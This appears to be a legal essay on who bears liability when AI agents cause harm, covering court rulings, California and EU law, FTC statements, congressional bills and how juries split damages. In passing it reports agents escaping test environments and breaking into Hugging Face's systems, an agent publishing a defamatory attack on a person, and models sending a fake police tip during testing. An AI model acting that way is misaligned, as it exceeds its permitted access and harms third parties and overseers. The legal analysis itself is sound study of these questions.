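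Negligence can apply to gifts. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder knowing that a rung is cracked may be liable when it breaks. Similarly, a volunteer who knew that agents were publishing libels and still let them publish without review by default would face some risk of liability, and a disclaimer in the code would not protect them from a claim by a stranger such as Shambaugh. Courts are still likely to be cautious, because anyone can alter open-source code, its authors cannot recall the copies, and large judgments could drive volunteers away. For a harm like Shambaugh's, this is the most persuasive of the four answers, at least until the maker learns of the danger.

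### "Users can check": the German ruling on Google's AI summaries

Developers also argue that users know AI makes mistakes and can check its answers. A regional court in Munich rejected this argument in a judgment against Google dated 28 May 2026. The case concerned the AI summaries Google shows above its search results. In January, someone searched for a publishing company's name with the German word for "scam". The summary began with "yes" and accused the company of luring customers into subscription traps and frequently changing its name. According to the publisher, the system had mixed it up with unrelated businesses.

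The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and directed the lawyers to an online form, which they used. According to the publisher, a search on 10 February still produced much the same summary. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

Google argued in court that the links beside each summary showed that it was based on other people's websites, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that readers might be able to check the summaries. But LG München I (2026) explains that whoever makes a statement is normally still liable for it even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule when people read only a newspaper's front page. The summary made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look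 further. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

The court also considered who was better placed to check the summary. Google could have compared it with the pages it drew on, but had not done so even after the complaint. Such a comparison is close to Yao's grounding requirement. The publisher could not usefully sue the websites, because they had never made the false statement.

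The same reasoning applies even more strongly to an agent that publishes on its own. Readers of the Rathbun post had no convenient links for checking its claims, and some of them took the agent's side. The argument that users can check the output is weak when the person at risk is a third party whose reputation depends on whether strangers check. It is stronger when the user is also the person at risk, such as an accountant who relies on a chatbot's tax advice.

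American courts may give the ruling little weight. It is an interim injunction under German law on a company's reputation, not an award of damages for a defective product, and the publisher lost on some of the statements it challenged. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. Another German court, LG Berlin II (2026), took a different view on 1 June, when it rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated content about imitation scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges thought users would understand the summaries as drawn from other websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements. The law firm finds that approach more realistic, but still advises AI companies to have a procedure for checking a disputed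 answer against its sources after a complaint.

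## What statutes and regulators already settle

Most of the rules so far come from courts, which can disagree, as those in Munich and Berlin did over Google's summaries. Legislatures have settled a few questions. California has abolished one defence, and the European Union has set duties for suppliers and users of AI and revised its law on defective products. In Congress, proposals aimed at AI agents are still bills and drafts.

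### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*; LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). That wording covers model developers, framework makers and operators, including a hobbyist who runs free software.

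The statute preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A defendant may also offer evidence that another person or entity was at fault. The state Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence, according to a floor analysis (California Legislature, 2025).

Suppose a landlord's rent-collecting agent invents a debt and reports it to a credit agency, and a bank then refuses the tenant a loan. The landlord can't argue in defense that the agent acted on its own, but can still argue that the bank had another reason to refuse, that nobody would expect a program for sending reminders to file credit reports, or that the vendor should have built in a review step.

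AB 316 does not make anyone liable who was not liable before. The tenant still has to prove a claim, such as a breach of the duty of ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described that duty as existing law in its analysis of the bill. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

Barred arguments will sometimes be hard to tell from permitted ones. A developer might say that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, because the agent chose to do it. The statute preserves arguments about foreseeability, but the claim that the agent chose to act is the abolished defence. A sensible court would admit evidence of how the agent tends to behave, such as how often earlier versions invented debts, but would not accept the agent's independence as an excuse in itself.

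The statute also makes it harder to argue Yao's "computational frolic", in which the operator's vicarious liability ends because the agent substituted a goal of its own. In California, that argument would come close to the barred defence. The operator could reply that a claimant must prove the act fell within the agent's task to establish vicarious liability, so denying this is not a defence. Claimants can avoid the problem by suing the operator for its own negligence.

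AB 316 probably also stops a jury from assigning a percentage of the fault to the software, since the evidence it preserves concerns a "person or entity" and an AI agent is neither. This protects claimants, because an agent could not pay its share. The statute does not address how the jury divides fault among the human and corporate defendants.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union has set out in advance much of what developers and operators must do. Under its AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority, so the operator is usually the deployer. But someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, so the Rathbun operator, who called the project a social experiment, might owe none of a deployer's duties.

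Most of the duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts, and AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and running the water supply. A coding agent with a blog is not on the list. For systems that are, the duties cover much the same ground as Yao's test:

| Part of Yao's test | Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it |
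|---|---|---|
| Review gates | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and are aware that they may trust it too much | Provider |
| Autonomy the operator granted | Follow the instructions for use, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it | Deployer |
| Warning signs | Monitor the system; if it may present a risk even when used as instructed, tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use | Deployer |
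| Interaction log | Build in automatic logging | Provider |
| Interaction log | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider and deployer |

Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen job applicants, and the provider's instructions require a recruiter to confirm each rejection. If the employer turns the confirmations off, it breaches its duty to follow the instructions, even if no applicant is harmed. If the employer follows the instructions but a recruiter notices that the agent recommends rejecting nearly everyone over 50, the employer must suspend its use and report the problem. Yao would treat both events as evidence for a jury to weigh, but the AI Act imposes a definite duty in each case.

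The provider cannot leave all the oversight to its customers. Its oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the setting where people will use it. A more autonomous hiring agent therefore needs better controls from the start.

An operator can become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that sets a general office assistant to rank job applicants has changed its purpose in this way. The employer then owes a provider's duties for that system as well as an operator's. The original maker is no longer the system's provider, but it normally has to cooperate with the new one and supply technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Under Yao's test, by contrast, choosing an unsuitable task would increase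 the operator's share of the fault but would not give it a developer's duties.

Most of these duties are not yet binding. The EU had planned to apply them from 2 August 2026 but postponed them because the technical standards companies need were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A judge who hears a claim before then might use the AI Act as a guide to what a careful company would do, but could not treat a departure from these duties as a breach of the law.

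Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The Rathbun attack happened in February 2026, when these duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

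The AI Act contains no right to damages. An applicant who suspects that a hiring agent broke the rules can complain to the national authority, but would have to rely on another law to claim compensation.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers some kinds of harm from products that reach the European market after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older products. The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. European claimants will therefore not have to argue, as Garcia did in Florida, that an app is a product. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness.

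Suppose an agent that manages a flat turns off the heating in January to save the owner money. A pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins the downstairs neighbour's furniture. The neighbour sues the agent's developer. Once the neighbour has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, while protecting trade secrets.

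The court must presume that the agent was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent this kind of damage. A provider that omits human oversight may face the last of these presumptions once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the neighbour only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

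The disclosure rule resembles Yao's proposal to draw an adverse inference from missing logs, but it applies only to evidence that the company has at its disposal. It may not help if the agent never recorded its decisions.

Makers of ordinary goods are generally liable only for defects that existed when the goods went on sale. Under the new directive, a software company remains responsible for as long as it controls the product, for example by supplying updates. If an update in 2028 makes the heating agent more aggressive about saving money, the company is responsible for any defect the update introduces. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the agent safe. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts also consider its ability to learn after sale, which makes it harder for a company to blame what the agent learned in the flat.

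The directive also settles part of the division between operator and developer. If the flat's owner had switched off the messages asking her to confirm changes to the heating, and the agent was also defective, the company would still owe the neighbour the whole loss, because a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. How much autonomy the owner knowingly granted would matter only if the company later tried to recover some of the money from her. If she claims for her own ruined floor, however, the court can reduce or refuse her damages because of her own fault.

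More than one company can be liable to the neighbour, who can then recover the full amount from any of them. The manufacturer of a defective component is liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product, so a model developer may be liable for a defect in its model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer.

But the directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and damage to data not used for work at all. The death of Garcia's son is the kind of harm it covers. Damage to Shambaugh's reputation is not, though any medically recognised psychological harm from the attack would be. Heyneman lost only money, and PocketOS is a company, so neither could use the directive. Of the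 American incidents, it would help least in the one on which Yao based the test.

The directive also exempts free software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. This would protect a volunteer who publishes an agent framework, but a company that builds a paid service on the same code would be liable for defects, including those in the free part.

A directive needs national legislation to take effect, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. The German government approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its Product Liability Act of 1989. If the neighbour's country misses the deadline, the neighbour can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The EU's Court of Justice established this in *Faccini Dori v. Recreb* (1994), where an Italian woman tried to cancel an English course under a directive that Italy had not implemented. National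 courts must still interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the late country may have to compensate people for its delay.

The European Commission also proposed a measure for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive of 2022. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI's harmful output, which would have helped people suing operators as well as developers. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. EU law therefore has a common rule for developers' defective products but leaves operators' negligence to each country's law.

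### The White House and the Federal Trade Commission

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. This policy depends on courts knowing whom to hold liable, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects it to cause conflicts over who pays.

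Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson opposed new legislation for now and objected to language that treats AI agents like people, which he regards as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?"

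Bessent and Ferguson both reject the idea that an agent could be to blame, but they seem to hold different parties responsible. Bessent refers to "creators", who are developers, while Ferguson refers to the person who tells a tool to do something, who is normally its operator. The difference didn't matter when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both developer and operator. In the Rathbun case, Bessent's principle would make the framework maker or a model company liable, and Ferguson's would make the anonymous operator liable.

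Ferguson's record suggests that he takes the distinction seriously. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalise the developer of a multipurpose tool just because other people might use it to deceive. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in 2025. His present position is consistent with that dissent if he means that companies are responsible for agents they run themselves, but less so if he means that they are responsible for whatever their customers' agents do.

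The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. According to Zweifel-Keegan, press reports at the end of September confirmed that the agency had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers the companies' controls on agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents got out of test environments. The FTC has not yet accused any of them of breaking the law.

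The commitments that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September could also matter here. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Trump called them "morally binding". But a company that publicly promises audits and doesn't do them may be deceiving its customers, which the FTC can pursue. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Stanciuc connects this instruction with Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

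Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" creates no legal duty, because he made it in a speech. Zweifel-Keegan therefore goes too far when he thinks it has in effect created a federal standard for record-keeping. A company should still expect the FTC to ask who authorised an agent's task, what the agent was permitted to do and what limits applied. Yao would look for the same facts in the interaction log.

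### How a regulator's task differs from a court's

A regulator can act without an injured claimant. Under the AI Act, an authority could inspect the hiring agent before it had rejected anyone, and order the company to correct or withdraw it. A court normally hears about the agent only after an applicant has been turned down for a job, and must then decide whether the agent was the reason.

Where a legislature or agency has written down a duty, companies can also read it before a regulator applies it. From 2027, the deployer of a hiring agent will know that it must assign a trained person to supervise it. In a negligence case, the jury decides afterwards whether the supervision was reasonable. The jury can consider unusual facts that no rule anticipated, but the company has less guidance beforehand. The FTC's standard falls between the two, because "unfair" is almost as open to interpretation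 as "reasonable".

A regulator punishes breaches, and the penalties need not match anyone's loss. If an authority fines the provider of the hiring agent €2 million and the deployer €500,000, each fine is for breaking a different rule, and the amounts don't mean that the provider was 80% responsible. The provider's breach does not reduce the deployer's fine, and the rejected applicant receives none of the money. The AI Act caps fines for these breaches at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). California's suit against OpenAI also seeks civil penalties.

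The FTC has less power to make companies pay. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the agency could not recover consumers' money under the provision it mainly used to sue in federal court. The FTC typically obtains an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it.

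Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the prospect of tort liability may also deter AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society depends on them to find these risks. Yao's test is open to this objection because warning signs count against whoever received them, so a company that does less safety testing may have fewer warnings to explain. Courts can treat companies as knowing what they should have found out, but a claimant then has to prove what testing would have revealed. A duty to monitor, like the one in the AI Act, is simpler to enforce because failing to monitor is itself a breach.

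### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc).

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the clearest example. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the present statute. The statute also punishes reckless damage, but only when the defendant accessed the computer intentionally.

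At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University described how odd this is. He said the long reports on the incident would "read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". If an employee had broken in, the company could be guilty because courts attribute an employee's intent to the employer, but software has no intent to attribute.

The privacy and cybersecurity lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that this excuse should not last. The first company whose agents hacked someone could say it had not known they were capable of it, but after several incidents no company can. This is a good argument that running such agents without better containment is reckless, but a weaker one that the company *intends* the next intrusion, because a company can know that agents sometimes escape without meaning them to enter a particular computer. A prosecutor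 would probably need evidence that someone saw an intrusion under way and let it continue.

Weil's warning is most convincing for crimes and for civil claims under hacking statutes, which usually require the same mental states as the crimes. It applies less to tort law as a whole, because negligence doesn't require intent. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's records system, the hospital and an injured patient could both argue that the company should have contained the agent. The hospital might still be unable to recover its purely financial losses, for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Roll Call, Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the FTC's powers could both be used to hold AI companies to account, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

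There are two other ways to close the gap without finding a guilty human. Ayres and Balkin propose an objective standard of care. A Rhode Island bill, described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, would instead have courts presume that an AI had whatever mental state a tort required, unless the defendant proved otherwise. It isn't obvious what would count as proof, since witnesses can hardly testify to what a model was thinking. Ayres and Balkin's standard seems easier to apply because it concerns the precautions people took.

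### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed at least three ways to assign liability for what AI agents do. None of the three is law, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senators Durbin and Hawley | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Representative Trahan |
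| Harm | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational injury, severe distress | Hacking | Harm by AI agents |
| Developer's liability | For careless design or warnings, broken warranties and dangerous defects | For lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking | Even if it took reasonable care |
| Does the operator's conduct matter? | Only if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the product | Yes, if it deploys an agent recklessly | It is not part of the reported standard |
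| Status | Introduced on 29 September 2025 and referred to committee | Announced on 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 |

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, is closest to ordinary product liability. A claimant who alleges a defective design would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Unlike the European directive, the bill covers injury to reputation. It would also let claimants sue over harm from before it became law, so it could apply to the attack on Shambaugh.

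The bill uses "deployer" for anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes, so the Rathbun operator would be one. A deployer who substantially modifies the product or intentionally misuses it becomes liable as if they were the developer. A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Rewriting SOUL.md would not qualify, since OpenClaw's default file invited changes. The operator's main failings were granting the agent too much freedom and not reading its posts, which was careless but probably not intentional misuse.

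Under the bill's "special rule for deployers", a deployer can be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction, or "cannot otherwise be made to answer". The deployer may then try to recover the money from the developer, though it would recover little from a bankrupt company. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer who has neither modified nor misused the product.

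Suppose Ana reads everything her agent posts while Ben reads nothing, and both agents have the same defect. If the developer is solvent, the court dismisses the claims against both of them. If it is bankrupt, both may owe the full amount. Ana's care makes no difference in either case. The stand-in rule is good for victims, who always have someone to sue, but it gives operators little reason to supervise their agents. It does give them a reason to choose a developer that can pay damages. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would override state law only where the two conflict, so state law could still make Ben liable for his own negligence.

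The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to unreasonably limit their liability, which would restrict the private bargaining that Gabison and Xian favour. It treats volunteers more harshly than Europe does. Its definition of "developer" doesn't require a commercial purpose, so someone who writes free software might be strictly liable for a dangerous defect.

The AI Agent Accountability Act is the bill that most resembles Yao's test, because it assigns separate responsibilities to operators and developers. Senator Josh Hawley said it would make firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. 葉 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. An operator would be liable if it knew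 that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to take reasonable precautions.

葉 describes a standard for developers that is closer to negligence than to the "reckless design" Hawley described, a difference that matters when executives could go to prison. Either version would largely close the gap Weil describes, since prosecutors would no longer need to show that a developer intended the intrusion. But the bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help with a libel or an unwanted sponsorship. Reports differ on the bill's status. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced, while the senators' press release, carried by Targeted News Service, only announces it.

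The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The bill is therefore aimed at people in Shambaugh's position, and a court could compensate him without considering permission scopes or review gates. Trahan has released only a discussion draft, and much will depend on how the final text defines a developer when one company makes the model and another makes the agent.

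Other proposals would protect developers. A federal policy framework summarised by The Fulcrum recommends that developers not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability. This wouldn't settle the Rathbun case, where the operator may have been careless without misusing the tool. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could override AB 316, and California defendants could then try again to blame the agent.

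## Dividing the damages

Until Congress acts, state law determines how an operator and a developer share a loss, and juries usually set the percentages. Jurors first decide which parties are liable, since a party doesn't owe a share merely for being involved.

The percentages apply only to loss that the parties caused together. For example, an operator whose only fault was ignoring a complaint owes nothing for damage done before the complaint arrived.

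### The Restatement's factors

Nearly every state compares the parties' responsibility in some form, and the American Law Institute (2000) devoted a volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts to how courts should make the comparison. Section 8 lists two kinds of factor. One is the nature of each party's risk-creating conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it or intent to cause the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

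Most of Yao's test fits under these headings. The operator's risk-creating conduct is granting the agent autonomy, and a jury can compare how much it granted with what a careful operator would have allowed for the same task. The word "knowingly" concerns awareness. An ignored warning is evidence of awareness or indifference, and the decision to carry on after it is a second piece of risk-creating conduct. The developer's risk-creating conduct is supplying an agent that lacked the safeguard, and its test results and customer complaints are evidence of what it knew.

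Intent will rarely matter, because few operators want their agents to hurt anyone. But if evidence emerged that the Rathbun operator had ordered the attack on Shambaugh, intent would probably outweigh every other factor. Under the Restatement, the operator would also be liable for the whole loss, even in a state where careless defendants owe only their own shares.

Yao's test leaves out the causal factor. A missing approval step should raise a company's share of the damages only to the extent that the step would probably have prevented the harm.

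The Restatement uses "responsibility" rather than "fault", which would be misleading because a product's maker can be liable without being careless. Courts have come to accept comparing one party's carelessness with another's strict liability. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court let juries weigh a driver's carelessness against a carmaker's strict liability for a defective door latch. A 2026 Colorado law requires a similar comparison for some discrimination claims involving automated decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This is the closest any state has come to legislating the division between operator and developer, though the law leaves the percentages to the court.

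A jury working through these factors can easily count one fact more than once. The Rathbun operator's message "you respond, dont ask me" granted the agent autonomy, and it is also evidence of indifference. Because the message answered a report of comments, a lawyer could also present it as an ignored warning. The jury would then have three reasons to raise the operator's share, all based on the same message.

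One way to avoid this is to ask what the party should have done differently. If two accusations have the same answer, such as "read the posts before they went out", they describe one failure. An ignored complaint deserves separate weight only if it called for something more, such as stopping the agent that afternoon. The jury needs to take the same care across parties. The shares must add up to 100%, so if a missing gate raises the framework maker's share, it already lowers the operator's, and the jury should not lower the operator's share again for the same reason.

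### A $300,000 example

Suppose a food blogger runs an agent that writes and publishes a daily newsletter about local restaurants. The agent invents an outbreak of food poisoning, and a restaurant that did nothing wrong loses $300,000. The blogger had let the agent publish issues without reading them first. A week earlier, another restaurant had complained about an invented hygiene rating, and the blogger corrected that line but changed nothing else. The agent's framework had no approval step for publishing. The model developer knew that its model tended to invent details when summarising reviews, and did not tell its customers.

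A jury finds the blogger 55% responsible, the framework maker 35% and the model developer 10%. Their shares are $165,000, $105,000 and $30,000. These percentages are illustrative, and a different jury could reasonably choose others.

If everyone can pay, the restaurant collects $300,000 and the choice of rule hardly matters to it. If the blogger is insolvent, the result depends on the state:

- **Several-only liability.** Each defendant owes only its own share. The restaurant collects $105,000 and $30,000, a total of $135,000, and bears the missing $165,000 itself.
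- **Joint and several liability.** The restaurant can collect the full $300,000 from either company. Whichever company pays can then ask the other for a contribution.
- **Reallocation.** The court divides the blogger's share between the two companies in the ratio 35 to 10. The framework maker owes about $233,333 and the model developer about $66,667, so the restaurant again collects $300,000.

Some states apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share of fault is above a threshold, often 50% or 51%. The restaurant still collects $135,000, the same as under several-only liability, because the only defendant above the threshold is the blogger, who has no money.

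Joint and several liability can be hard on a party with little responsibility. If the framework maker were a volunteer who could not pay either, the model developer would owe $300,000 for 10% of the responsibility. The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the insolvent party's share, and there is less reason to spare a company that helped cause the harm than a restaurant that did not. Reallocation is a reasonable compromise when at least two defendants can pay. It can also assign part of the unpaid share to a claimant who was partly at fault.

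Many several-only states make an exception for people who carry out a wrongful plan together. Yao treats the rule on such concerted action in the older Restatement (Second) of Torts as the most direct legal basis for the whole framework. The rule covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to another person's wrongdoing, so it might apply to a company that kept hosting an agent after learning that its customer was using it to spread libels. But the blogger and the two companies shared no wrongful plan, so the exception would not make them pay one another's shares of the damages.

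Changing the facts changes every party's share, even for parties who behaved as before. Suppose that, of the blogger's 55 points, 30 were for publishing unread and 25 for ignoring the complaint. Without the complaint, 75 points remain, and the jury must scale them up to 100%. Suppose also that the framework had a working approval step, on by default, and the blogger turned it off. This removes the framework maker's 35 points, leaving 30 points for the blogger and 10 for the model developer.

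| | Blogger | Framework maker | Model developer | Restaurant collects if the blogger is insolvent (several-only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 55%, $165,000 | 35%, $105,000 | 10%, $30,000 | $135,000 |
| No earlier complaint | 40%, $120,000 | 47%, $140,000 | 13%, $40,000 | $180,000 |
| No complaint, and a working gate that the blogger turned off | 75%, $225,000 | 0% | 25%, $75,000 | $75,000 |

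In the second row, the framework maker has the largest share, which is one thing Yao could mean by "primary" liability. In the third row, the model developer owes two and a half times as much as it did originally, although its conduct is the same. A model developer therefore has a financial reason to help prove that the framework was badly designed.

The third row is also the worst for the restaurant, because it leaves one fewer company to collect from. Real jurors would not do this arithmetic, and they might assign the blogger more than 30 points because turning off a safeguard is stronger evidence of awareness than never having had one.

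### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A federal jury in Miami divided a loss between an inattentive user and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

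The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which opposes Benavides' estate and Angulo, lists three safeguards they argued the car lacked. Geofencing would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road, much as a permission scope limits what an agent can do. A camera would have checked that he was watching the road. Automatic braking for objects outside the lane would have worked even if he was not watching.

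Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. He had not read the warnings, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also said that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the crash at that speed. The Chamber adds that braking for objects beside the road could make a car stop suddenly for nonexistent hazards and cause a collision behind it.

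In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that $19.5 million of Tesla's share was for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Florida generally uses several-only liability, so Tesla did not owe the other $86 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, probably for far less than that, since he was a private motorist.

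The jury could assign McGee a share of the fault even though he had settled, because Florida law divides fault among everyone responsible, not just the defendants at trial. In a state with a similar rule, OpenClaw's maker could try to shift most of the responsibility for the attack on Shambaugh to the anonymous operator. States differ on whether a jury may assign fault to an unidentified person. In states that allow it, Shambaugh would go without the operator's share of the damages.

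The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which juries do not split by percentage of fault. Tesla therefore owed $243 million in all, nearly twice the total value of the injuries, though it bore a third of the responsibility.

The percentages could still affect the punitive award. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Tesla argues that only its own share of the compensatory damages counts, which would make the cap about $128 million. If the full $129 million counted, the cap would be $387 million and the award would stand. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's reading, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argues that the US Constitution bars punitive damages in this case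 from exceeding compensatory damages.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Tesla's supporters filed briefs in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Other courts should be cautious about borrowing the 67/33 split, even if it survives. The jurors gave no reasons for it, and Tesla complains that they heard prejudicial evidence about other accidents, Elon Musk's predictions and Tesla's handling of the crash data. Tesla's objection to the crash-data evidence has since weakened. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an outside researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

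A driver also differs from an agent's operator. McGee was in the car with a wheel and brake within reach, had a legal duty to watch the road, and made his final mistake seconds before the crash. An operator usually makes the important choices earlier, when deciding what the agent may do, and may be asleep when it acts. The software takes the last step, which weakens the causal connection between the operator's choices and the harm. But McGee had only moments to prevent the harm, while the Rathbun operator could have changed the instructions on any day the agent was running.

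Tesla warned drivers to stay attentive, although the plaintiffs argued that its marketing encouraged inattention. Suppliers of AI agents, by contrast, often promote their ability to work unattended, so an operator who leaves one alone is arguably less blameworthy than McGee.

### How people divide blame for what an AI does

Jurors bring their own intuitions about blame to dividing damages. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), Carro and Lagnado asked 50 people about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45. The standardised effect size was 0.66, which researchers usually call medium.

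A second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had decided:

| What the user chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
| Only the goal | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |

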